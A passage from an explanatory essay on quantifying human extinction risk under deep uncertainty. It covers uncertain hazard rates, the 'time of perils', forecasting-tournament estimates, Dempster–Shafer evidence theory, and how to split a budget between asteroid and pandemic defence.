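Averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer because the chance of survival does not fall in a straight line as the rate rises. At 0.5% a year, humanity has a 22% chance of surviving 300 years. Lowering the rate to zero adds 78 percentage points, while raising it by the same amount, to 1%, removes only 17. For someone who thinks zero and 1% are equally likely, the chance of survival is therefore 52%, whereas averaging the rates first gives 22%. A curve that bends this way is called convex, and because of this shape, averaging the rates first never overstates the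 chance of survival.

The bend hardly matters over short periods. With the four rates in the table, both methods give a 97.3% chance of surviving ten years. Over a century they give 82% and 76%, and the gap keeps widening.

It is also possible to calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate. Score survival as 1 and extinction as 0, and let *S* be the chance of survival at a given rate. The variance of the outcome, a standard measure of spread, has two parts:

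average of *S*(1 − *S*) + variance of *S*

The first part is the randomness that would remain even if everyone knew the rate, and the second comes from not knowing the rate. With the four rates above, not knowing the rate accounts for less than 1% of the variance in a forecast for one year, 46% for a century and 69% for 300 years.

### Why an unknown constant rate looks like a falling one

If humanity survives the next 300 years, people should consider the higher rates less likely. They would lower the probability of the 1 in 100 rate from 25% to about 2%, because humanity would probably have died out by then at that rate. Their average estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.28% to 0.05%, and after 3,000 years of survival it would be 0.007%. The actual risk would not have changed, but people would have learned that it is probably one of the lower rates.

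The same thing happens when the prior covers every possible rate instead of four. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which gives a rate *h* the probability density

*p*(*h*) = *b*^*a* *h*^(*a* − 1) e^(−*bh*) ÷ Γ(*a*)

The average rate is *a*/*b*, with *b* measured in years. A small *a* spreads the probability over a very wide range of rates, and a large *a* concentrates it near the average. The number Γ(*a*) makes the probabilities add up to one.

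To find the expected survival over *t* years, multiply the density by the survival probability e^(−*ht*) and integrate over all rates. The multiplication turns e^(−*bh*) into e^(−(*b* + *t*)*h*), so the integral has the same form as before, with *b* + *t* in place of *b*. The result is

S(*t*) = (*b* ÷ (*b* + *t*))^*a*

This curve's hazard rate is *a*/(*b* + *t*). It starts at the average rate, *a*/*b*, and falls every year, even though the true rate is constant.

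Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this idea to explain why people in experiments value delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them fell with time. He worked out the case *a* = 1, where survival follows the hyperbola *b* ÷ (*b* + *t*). This is also Gott's rule if *b* is humanity's present age. Someone who started out thinking every rate equally likely, and then updated only on 200,000 years of survival, would arrive at that distribution and at Gott's 0.15% risk over 300 years.

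The chance of survival depends on more than the average rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) compares several priors with the same average and shows that they produce different survival curves. Every row below has an average rate of 0.2% a year.

| Prior | Survival over 300 years | Survival over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 55% | 0.2% |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 5,000 | 56% | 0.9% |
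| *a* = 1, *b* = 500 | 63% | 14% |
| *a* = 0.1, *b* = 50 | 82% | 66% |

The last prior implies a high chance of survival because it puts half its probability on rates below about 1 in 84,000 a year. Its average is still 0.2% because it gives a small probability to very high rates.

Economists know this result from valuing benefits in the distant future. At an interest rate *r*, a dollar received in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) dollars today, the same expression as for survival at a constant hazard rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when future interest rates are unknown, people should average the values of e^(−*rt*), not the rates. A scenario with a high rate soon contributes almost nothing to that average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest one considered possible. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman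 (2001) applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists. They disagreed enough to make the combined rate decline significantly over time, even if each of them believed in a constant rate.

Economists have disputed whether Weitzman's average is the right guide to investment. That dispute does not affect the survival calculation, because the overall probability of surviving is by definition the average of the survival probabilities under each possible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is.

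### How much depends on the weights

No observation supports the equal weights in the example. If the 1 in 100 rate instead has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, the chance of surviving 300 years drops from 69% to 31%.

Over longer periods, the expected chance of survival depends almost entirely on the lowest rates. The two lowest account for 97% of it over 3,000 years. Someone who considered only the two highest rates and weighted them equally would estimate a 39% chance of surviving 300 years and a 2.5% chance of surviving 3,000.

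Experience could eventually rule out the high rates, but a century of survival would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, because it would be only about 1% more likely under the lower risk.

The online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about Stern's assumed risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The essay objects that nobody can be certain of the rate, and mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%.

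The essay also gives a 5% to 10% probability that some development will make humanity permanently safe. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. At Stern's rate, a 5% chance of permanent safety raises humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 1 in 22,000 to 5%, but raises its chance of lasting 300 years only from 74% to 75%.

A modest-sounding claim about the distant future can imply an extreme claim about each century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of humanity lasting a billion years requires a risk of about 1 in 4 million per century, which is 400 times lower than Ord's estimate of the risk from natural hazards alone.

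### Rising, falling and temporarily high risk

If the rate changes, survival depends on the sum of the yearly rates:

S(*t*) ≈ e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₜ))

The table compares four paths that all start at 0.2% a year, or about 18% per century.

| Path of the yearly risk | Survival over 300 years | Survival over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 25% | practically zero |
| Stays at 0.2% | 55% | 0.2% |
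| Halves every century | 70% | 67% |
| Falls to 0.001% after one century | 82% | 80% |

Humanity can have a good chance of lasting indefinitely even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. If the risk halves every century, all the future yearly rates add up to about 0.4, so the chance of survival never falls below about 67%. *The discount rate is not zero*, another online essay, doubts that the risk will ever disappear, but over 300 years a yearly risk of 0.001% gives almost the same chance of survival as a risk of zero.

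The last path in the table is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". He imagined that civilisations learn to make world-altering technology before they learn to control it. Some destroy themselves, and the rest place limits on the technology and become much safer.

Some of the danger may also come from events that happen only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes "state risks", which continue as long as a dangerous situation lasts, from "transition risks", which accompany a change. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year that it exists, while the creation of AI far more capable than people might be dangerous mainly while it happens. Suppose that transition has a 10% chance of causing extinction and there is no risk afterwards. Humanity's chance of surviving 300 years is then 90%, but treating the 10% as a risk repeated every century would give 73%.

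### Evidence for a rising risk

Before the twentieth century, humanity had no obvious way to kill itself off. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists several that have appeared since, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and suggests that any species with general intelligence may acquire such means soon after it becomes technological. Humanity is the only example behind this inference and has not yet destroyed itself, so its history is better evidence that new technology creates dangers than that those dangers are usually fatal.

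*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues against the view that today's risk is high but will soon fall. If the risk is high because technology has become powerful, more powerful technology should raise it further unless people also become much better at managing it.

We may not be able to avoid harmful inventions without also giving up useful ones. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Von Neumann thought even military secrecy worked for only perhaps five years.

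### Evidence for a temporary peril

Humanity has a good chance of surviving a time of perils only if that period is short. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of survival is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 33% if it lasts five and 11% if it lasts ten. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds none of them strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk many times over. His example is a country with 5% of the world's population that protects only its own citizens. If it came to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. He thinks the risk would have to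 fall by much more than this change could achieve.

Economists offer a more detailed argument. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the risk δ depends on the output of consumer goods, *C*, and of safety goods, *H*:

δ = *k* *C*^ε *H*^(−β)

Here *k*, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety goods halves it. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their welfare, while they have more to lose by dying, so moving workers and research into safety becomes worthwhile. Under some assumptions, the risk rises at first and then falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad calls this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with a curve some economists have proposed for pollution as countries grow richer.

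Clancy cites some evidence that rich societies shift towards safety. Health has taken a growing share of total spending and research, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But while people who pay for medicine or cleaner air get much of the benefit themselves, a country that pays to prevent human extinction gets only a small part of the benefit. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others. Thorstad makes this objection, and Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could keep the risk from falling.

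Thorstad also doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Engineered diseases and AI become more dangerous as technology improves. Safety research can create dangers of its own, since a system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to deflect one towards it.

Settling other planets is the third reason. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, so settlements would protect humanity well against natural disasters. But removing all natural risk would barely change Ord's estimate of the total risk for the coming century, since he attributes nearly all of it to man-made dangers. Settlement would help much more if it also stopped man-made disasters from spreading, but some writers argue that it would increase the danger by leading to wars in space.

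Powerful AI could be the largest source of risk, but it could also end the time of perils by managing every other danger. Thorstad leaves out the second outcome, which *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers possible but unlikely.

The tournament's forecasts provide some evidence about what people expect. Clancy reports the median probabilities that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Specialists gave 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. Spreading the risk evenly over each period gives these yearly rates:

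| Period | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

In the specialists' figures, the risk more than doubles and then falls to a seventh of its peak, which looks like a time of perils. But the later fall might reflect uncertainty rather than an expectation that the world will become safer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such attacks will prove easy and a 90% chance that they will prove practically impossible. If attacks are easy, one will probably happen within a few decades, so this person's cumulative forecast climbs to about 10% and then levels off. The implied yearly risk falls even though the person expects no improvement in safety. The median for each date may also come from a different person, so the medians may not describe any one person's view.

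### Dangers not yet conceived

A forecast of how known dangers will change leaves out those that nobody has thought of. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, published in 1726, astronomers fear that the Sun will swallow the Earth or burn out, or that a comet will destroy us. Someone making a more careful list that year might have added plague, famine and war, but would have missed asteroids, which astronomers first discovered in 1801, and every danger from modern technology. By Ord's figures, even a complete list of natural hazards would have left out more than 99.9% of the risk in the present century.

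The list would still have worked well for about two centuries, because people had no weapon that could plausibly kill everyone. It then became badly outdated within a few decades.

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, so Gerig and colleagues exaggerate when they write that "before the 1930's no one could have imagined the threat of nuclear war". Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, is about robots that wipe out almost all of humanity, and in 1925 governments signed a treaty banning the use of germ weapons in war. A well-read person in 1926 could have listed early versions of all three dangers, but would have had little basis for giving them probabilities. As late as 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

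Today's novels and speculative papers may likewise describe some of the main dangers of the next century, along with many that will come to nothing. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses a danger that could arise if quantum theory is wrong and someone can build technology based on a better theory within the next 30 years. The author admits that many readers may find his credences high, and attributes this partly to his own views about quantum theory and consciousness. He also warns against letting many very improbable dangers paralyse decision-making. A list of every danger anyone has imagined would be useless unless people could also judge which ones to take seriously.

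People can foresee some future dangers in outline. They can expect new kinds of weapons, for example, without knowing how the weapons will work, and can give such dangers a placeholder probability, as Ord did for unforeseen risks. One way to choose that probability is to count past cases. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, advanced AI and man-made climate change all became serious concerns during the past century. Suppose four new dangers appear per century on average, at random times, and none ever goes away. If each adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk, together they create a 2% risk over the next century and, because they accumulate, a 16% risk over 300 years.

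But the number of new dangers is easier to estimate than the risk each one adds. If each adds a 0.001% chance of extinction per year, the risk over 300 years is only 1.8%, and if each adds 0.1%, it is 80%. The four past cases don't help much in choosing between these figures, because none has caused extinction and people still disagree about how likely each is to do so.

Other gaps cannot be described even roughly. Humanity's long survival is evidence against a high risk from undiscovered natural hazards, but no similar record exists for future inventions. Those inventions will also bring protections that no one can list yet. Someone trying to predict future inventions in 1726 would have missed antibiotics and asteroid surveys as well as nuclear weapons. An incomplete list therefore does not by itself show that the total risk is higher than the estimate.

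### How people respond to danger

Even a well-understood danger has no fixed rate, because people try to stop disasters and to survive them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a prediction of extinction needs both evidence of an extreme disaster and reasons why people could not intervene, why no group would survive, and why any survivors could not adapt. People may become better or worse at intervening, surviving and adapting over 300 years.

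Published risk estimates can also change how people respond to the risk. In Aschenbrenner's model, richer people who recognise a danger spend more on safety. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that recognising the danger could instead lead people to spend less. They consider families whose members care about their descendants. If births balance deaths, such a family can expect to continue after its current members die, so individual deaths give it no reason to prefer benefits now to benefits later. The risk of extinction does give it a reason, because extinction would leave no descendants. With a yearly extinction risk *M*, the family values a benefit *t* years away at (1 − *M*)^*t* times the value of the same benefit now.

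At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit a century away is worth 90% of the same benefit today, and at 1% a year it is worth 37%. A project that costs 1 unit now and returns 2 units in a century is therefore worthwhile at the lower risk but not at the higher one. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely.

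The effect may be small in practice. Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically assume people discount the future by about 5% a year, so an extra 0.1% would change little. The argument is also weaker for measures that reduce the risk immediately, since people don't have to wait a century for the benefit.

If people work harder to reduce a risk when a forecast worries them, as Rowe and Beard expect, only some forecasts will still be correct after publication. Suppose the risk over 300 years would be 20% if nobody responded to forecasts, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to work that lowers the risk by 0.4 points. Publishing 20% would reduce the risk to 12%, but publishing 12% would reduce it only to about 15%. Only a forecast of about 14.3% would match the risk that remained after people responded. A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond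 can instead publish separate estimates for different levels of effort.

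## Ways to express ignorance, with and without probability

Three people could each put the risk of human extinction over the next 300 years at about 10% for different reasons, which the figure alone would not show. One trusts a model with a constant yearly risk of 1 in 2,850. Another thinks there is a one in ten chance that some future technology will kill everyone, and sees no other danger. The third has no model, but feels that 1% is too low and 50% too high.

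### The case for a single number

Many Bayesians think a single probability is enough to express how uncertain a person is about an event. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Someone who would bet on an event at odds of two to one, but no worse, gives it a probability of one third. The economist Ellsberg explains in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that the basic test is to ask which of two events a person would rather stake a prize on.

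Suppose you can win $100 by betting either that a certain volcano will erupt within ten years or that a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 will be red. If you choose the volcano when four of the balls are red and the urn when six are, you are acting as if the chance of an eruption is between 4% and 6%.

The statistician Leonard Savage listed rules that a rational person's choices should satisfy. One is that, for any two bets, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Another is the "sure-thing principle", which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that payment should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who follows all his rules behaves as if they had a probability for every event. Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty seems to disappear, because people's choices reveal their probabilities.

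If a government cares only about expected cost, and would pay $1 billion but not $2 billion to remove a danger that would cost $1 trillion, it is acting as if the danger's probability is between 0.1% and 0.2%. Inferring a probability of extinction this way is harder, because what people would pay to prevent extinction also depends on how bad they think it would be.

A Bayesian can also handle ignorance about which model is right by averaging over models, just as over hazard rates. As Knight conceded, a single decision needs nothing more than this average.

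### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg thought many reasonable people break Savage's rules when they know little about the odds. He described two urns, each holding 100 balls coloured red or black. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other could have any mixture. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random wins $100.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour they bet on, they prefer the 50–50 urn to the unknown one. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, although the two must add up to one. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but he cited a nearly identical experiment that supported them.

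EconPort, an online economics resource, describes another version with a single urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, they typically switch to black, because they know that 60 balls would then win. The switch breaks the sure-thing principle, since adding yellow improved both bets equally.

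Ellsberg concluded that people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought they might just need more practice with the axioms. Anyone who dislikes the unknown urn can also toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. If a fraction *r* of the balls are red, the chance of winning is then

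½*r* + ½(1 − *r*) = ½

This is the same chance the 50–50 urn offers. But the coin toss works only because people can choose which colour to bet on, and nobody can use a coin to decide whether to gain from humanity's survival or its extinction.

The experiment shows how people choose, but it doesn't settle how they should. Like the fair coin and the unseen one, the two urns have equal probabilities based on very different evidence. If someone draws ten red balls in a row from each urn, putting each ball back before drawing the next, the chance that the next ball is red is still 50% for the known urn. For the unknown urn, it rises to about 92% if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

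### Distributions over the hazard rate

A Bayesian can record this difference by giving a probability distribution over the yearly hazard rate. Someone certain that the rate is 1 in 2,850 puts all the probability on that value. Someone unsure whether a danger is real might give a 10.5% probability to a rate of 1% a year and the rest to a rate of zero. Both would put the risk over 300 years at about 10%.

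After a century without a catastrophe, the first person would still put the risk over the following 300 years at 10%, while the second would lower their estimate to about 4%. A study that could establish whether the danger is real would help only the second person.

But the shape of the distribution is arbitrary, even when it looks neutral. Suppose all you know is that the yearly risk of extinction is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. If you treat every rate in that range as equally likely, humanity has a 32% chance of surviving 300 years. If you treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, it has an 82% chance.

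Lohn (2026) makes a similar objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He writes that distributions are simple and familiar but impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies.

### Imprecise probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range of values, with no distribution specified over that range. In the urn with three colours, the probability of red is exactly one third, while the probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Similarly, someone who thinks the yearly extinction risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 can put the risk over 300 years between 3% and 26%, without claiming that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends.

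One drawback is that evidence may not narrow the range. If someone puts the chance that a new technology is lethal at 1% to 20%, evidence that is twice as likely if the technology is lethal as if it isn't widens the range to 2% to 33%. Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% will never narrow it.

Readers also tend to turn a range back into a single number. Rowe and Beard cite a published estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. They warn that policymakers and journalists often take the average of such a range, or one end of it, as the prediction. The ordinary average here is 3.5% a year, which would make war almost certain within 300 years. The geometric mean is about 0.08% a year, which implies a risk of about 22% over the same period.

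Other readers see a wide range and conclude that the experts know too little to be worth listening to. Rowe and Beard think people should instead give a danger more attention when the upper end of the range is high, especially if it stays high after a lot of research. Their advice is reasonable for a danger that scientists have studied for decades. But the upper end can also be high because nobody has studied the danger, so it is a poor way to rank new risks.

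### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are in a finding. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Beard and colleagues recommend this approach to people who study existential risk.

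For example, scientists could say with high confidence that an asteroid at least 1 km across is very unlikely to hit the Earth in the next 300 years. Someone might also think an engineered disease is very unlikely to kill everyone in that time, but have low confidence in that judgement. Stating the confidence level lets readers know that new evidence could easily change the second judgement.

The IPCC's likelihood terms are too coarse for estimates of extinction risk. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 0% to 10%, which covers the tournament superforecasters' 1%, the specialists' 6% and the public's 1 in 15 million. With a confidence scale, authors might also report only what they are confident about, leaving out most of what anyone can say about extinction. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the panel has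 spent 25 years working out better ways to include findings that matter for policy but deserve less confidence.

### Belief and plausibility

An ordinary probability of 30% for survival implies 70% for extinction. Beard and colleagues describe a method from a 2013 review by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel in which the two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. The assessor judges separately how far a piece of evidence supports each outcome. In Beard and colleagues' illustration, human adaptability might give a 30% probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it doesn't, with the other 60% assigned to neither outcome.

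Lohn recommends a related approach called evidence theory, or Dempster–Shafer theory. "Belief" in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. For instance, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the other 20% counts as ignorance, not as evidence of innocence, because an unreliable accusation can still be true.

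Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die, only three sides of which you have seen. One has a star and two are blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. If asked for a probability, you might instead assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and answer 1/3.

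Lohn writes an expert's view of a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, so belief is C and plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives a probability of 1/3.

He applies this to the 25% that the worried participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI. Many triplets produce that number, including these two:

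| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the top triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely. A policymaker who trusts this expert should decide whether to accept a one in four risk, and has little reason to pay for more research. An expert with the bottom triplet has hardly any evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing, so research could change the estimate completely.

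Triplets can also show where people disagree. The project's sceptics put the risk at 0.1%, so the worried group's estimate was 250 times higher. Lohn shows that both groups could still have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks, based on their arguments, that their beliefs did differ.

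The claim that both triplets in the table mean 25% depends on Lohn's formula. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would leave the first at 25% but raise the second to 49.9%. His formula also gives odd results when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. It converts the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] to a probability of 100%, although the expert knows almost nothing.

Another weakness of plausibility as a guide to policy is that any danger nobody understands has a plausibility near 100%, even if it seems absurd. Lohn suggests that widespread ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high plausibilities and lead governments to act more aggressively, but plausibility alone can't show which dangers to tackle.

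### Combining experts' evidence

Evidence theory has further problems when several experts disagree. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, meaning that neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%.

If each expert assigns the rest of their belief to no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what remains, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance.

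| What the rest of each triplet means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

In the middle case, the choice of rule alone changes the plausibility by a factor of nearly eight. The 4.2% is also lower than either expert's figure, because Dempster's rule treats their doubts as separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. Treating them as separate is wrong if both experts formed their views from the same articles. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average and would give about 17%. Experts on extinction often rely on the same few books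 and papers, so they are rarely independent.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that nuclear war will cause the next global catastrophe and gives 1% to a pandemic. Another is 99% sure that AI will cause it and also gives 1% to a pandemic. The pandemic is the only cause they both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule would assign almost all the weight to ignorance, which is more sensible but nearly useless.

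Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give such different results is an important shortcoming. He also admits that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", with less practice than they have had at estimating probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication, and even Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of evidence theory, agrees that belief and plausibility are a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Policymakers can get much of the benefit from these two questions without using any of the combination rules.

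### How well existing methods handle uncertainty

Beard and colleagues graded ten methods of estimating existential risk on how well they handle uncertainty. They asked whether each method lets people state how uncertain they are, whether it tends to ignore or compound uncertainty, and whether it helps overcome bias.

| Grade | Methods |
|---|---|
| High | Bayesian networks; adapting large scientific models, such as climate models |
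| Medium | Structured questioning of experts |
| Low | Extrapolation and simple models; fault trees; expert surveys, with or without weights; prediction markets |
| Very low | Doomsday and similar arguments; one person's opinion |

These are informal judgements, but they show a mismatch. Beard and colleagues knew of no one who had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly, while 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

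Structured questioning can draw out knowledge that a survey would miss. In unpublished work that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, the experts gave useful answers that broadly agreed. One still thought such a disease was impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

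People often leave out their uncertainty even when a method lets them include it. Beard and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation, since experts who admit to being unsure may seem less credible. A few hours of basic training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few who publish estimates mention having had such training.

Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining methods, and proposed showing a panel of experts all the results before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues worry that this would blend different perspectives into one and discourage researchers by adding to the cost. They would rather people chose whichever method suits their purpose. Keeping the results separate also makes it easier to see when a conclusion depends on the method.

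In a reply summarised in his GCRI piece *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum noticed that the methods graded higher for quality were generally harder to use. He also argued that people don't always need a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But few actions have no downside, and anyone who has to choose between two dangers needs at least a rough comparison.

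Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that better methods take more effort, but think researchers could easily improve the quality and ease of use of their work. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, also urge the field to adopt newer techniques from risk assessment. Researchers can make some improvements without new techniques, for example by explaining how they got the numbers they publish.

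### What a statement of the risk should include

A useful statement of the risk should specify the outcome, the time period, the method, a range, the quality of the evidence, and what would change the estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control separately, because evidence for one doesn't establish another. It declines to give a probability for any of them, but people who do give probabilities can make the same distinctions.

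The table applies this list to two estimates, one for natural hazards and one from the 2022 tournament.

| | Natural hazards | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Death of all humans | Population below 5,000 |
| Horizon | 300 years | To 2100 |
| Method | Likelihood of surviving the past 200,000 years | Personal judgement |
| Range | Probably below 0.34%, almost certainly below 2.1% | Group medians of 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI specialists) |
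| Quality of evidence | Good for old hazards, weaker where modern life has made them worse | Poor: no past cases, and answers may depend on the wording |
| What would change it | Earlier human fossils, or evidence that survival was unusually lucky | Evidence about whether AI systems can escape human control |

The first range gives upper limits. The second runs from one group's median estimate to the other's, and the true risk from AI could easily be outside it.

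Newspapers and policymakers often have room for only one sentence. It should still include the outcome, the time frame and the source of the number: "In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100." This is longer than "AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone", but it makes clear that the 3% is an opinion rather than a measurement.

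## Setting priorities when the risk is deeply uncertain

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing rare disasters even when experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 100 or more. Economists, philosophers and planners have proposed several rules for such decisions, but the rules can lead to opposite choices.

### One budget, two dangers

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on reducing the risk of human extinction over the next century. It can spend the money on asteroids, on engineered pandemics, or half on each.

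The asteroid risk is small and comparatively well measured. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. The higher figure matches Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per century. We assume that the full budget would buy enough telescopes and deflection tests to halve the risk.

The risk from engineered pandemics is far less certain. Clancy used forecasts from the 2022 tournament to derive two estimates of the yearly extinction risk once such weapons become feasible: 0.00016% for the superforecasters and 0.023% for the specialists, about 140 times as high. Perhaps hardly any engineered disease could kill everyone, so the example also includes a rate of 1 in a billion a year. It assumes that each rate applies from today and that the full budget would lower the pandemic risk by 1%, however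 large that risk is.

Half the budget achieves about 70% of the full budget's effect, because the government funds the best projects first. The table shows the reduction in extinction risk over the century, in chances per million.

| Spending | Pandemic risk very low | Superforecasters' rate | Specialists' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on asteroids | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half on each | 0.35 | 1.5 | 159 |
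| All on pandemics | 0.001 | 1.6 | 226 |

### Expected value

The standard rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If the three pandemic rates are equally likely, spending everything on pandemics lowers the risk by an average of 76 in a million. An even split lowers it by 53 in a million, and spending everything on asteroids lowers it by 0.5 in a million.

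The specialists' rate accounts for 99% of the benefit from spending on pandemics. Even if that rate had only a 1 in 400 chance of being right, and the very low rate were correct otherwise, spending on pandemics would still be a better use of the money than spending on asteroids. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* makes a similar point about risks of very different sizes. If the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next is 1 in 10 billion, cutting the largest by 10% does more good than halving all the others.

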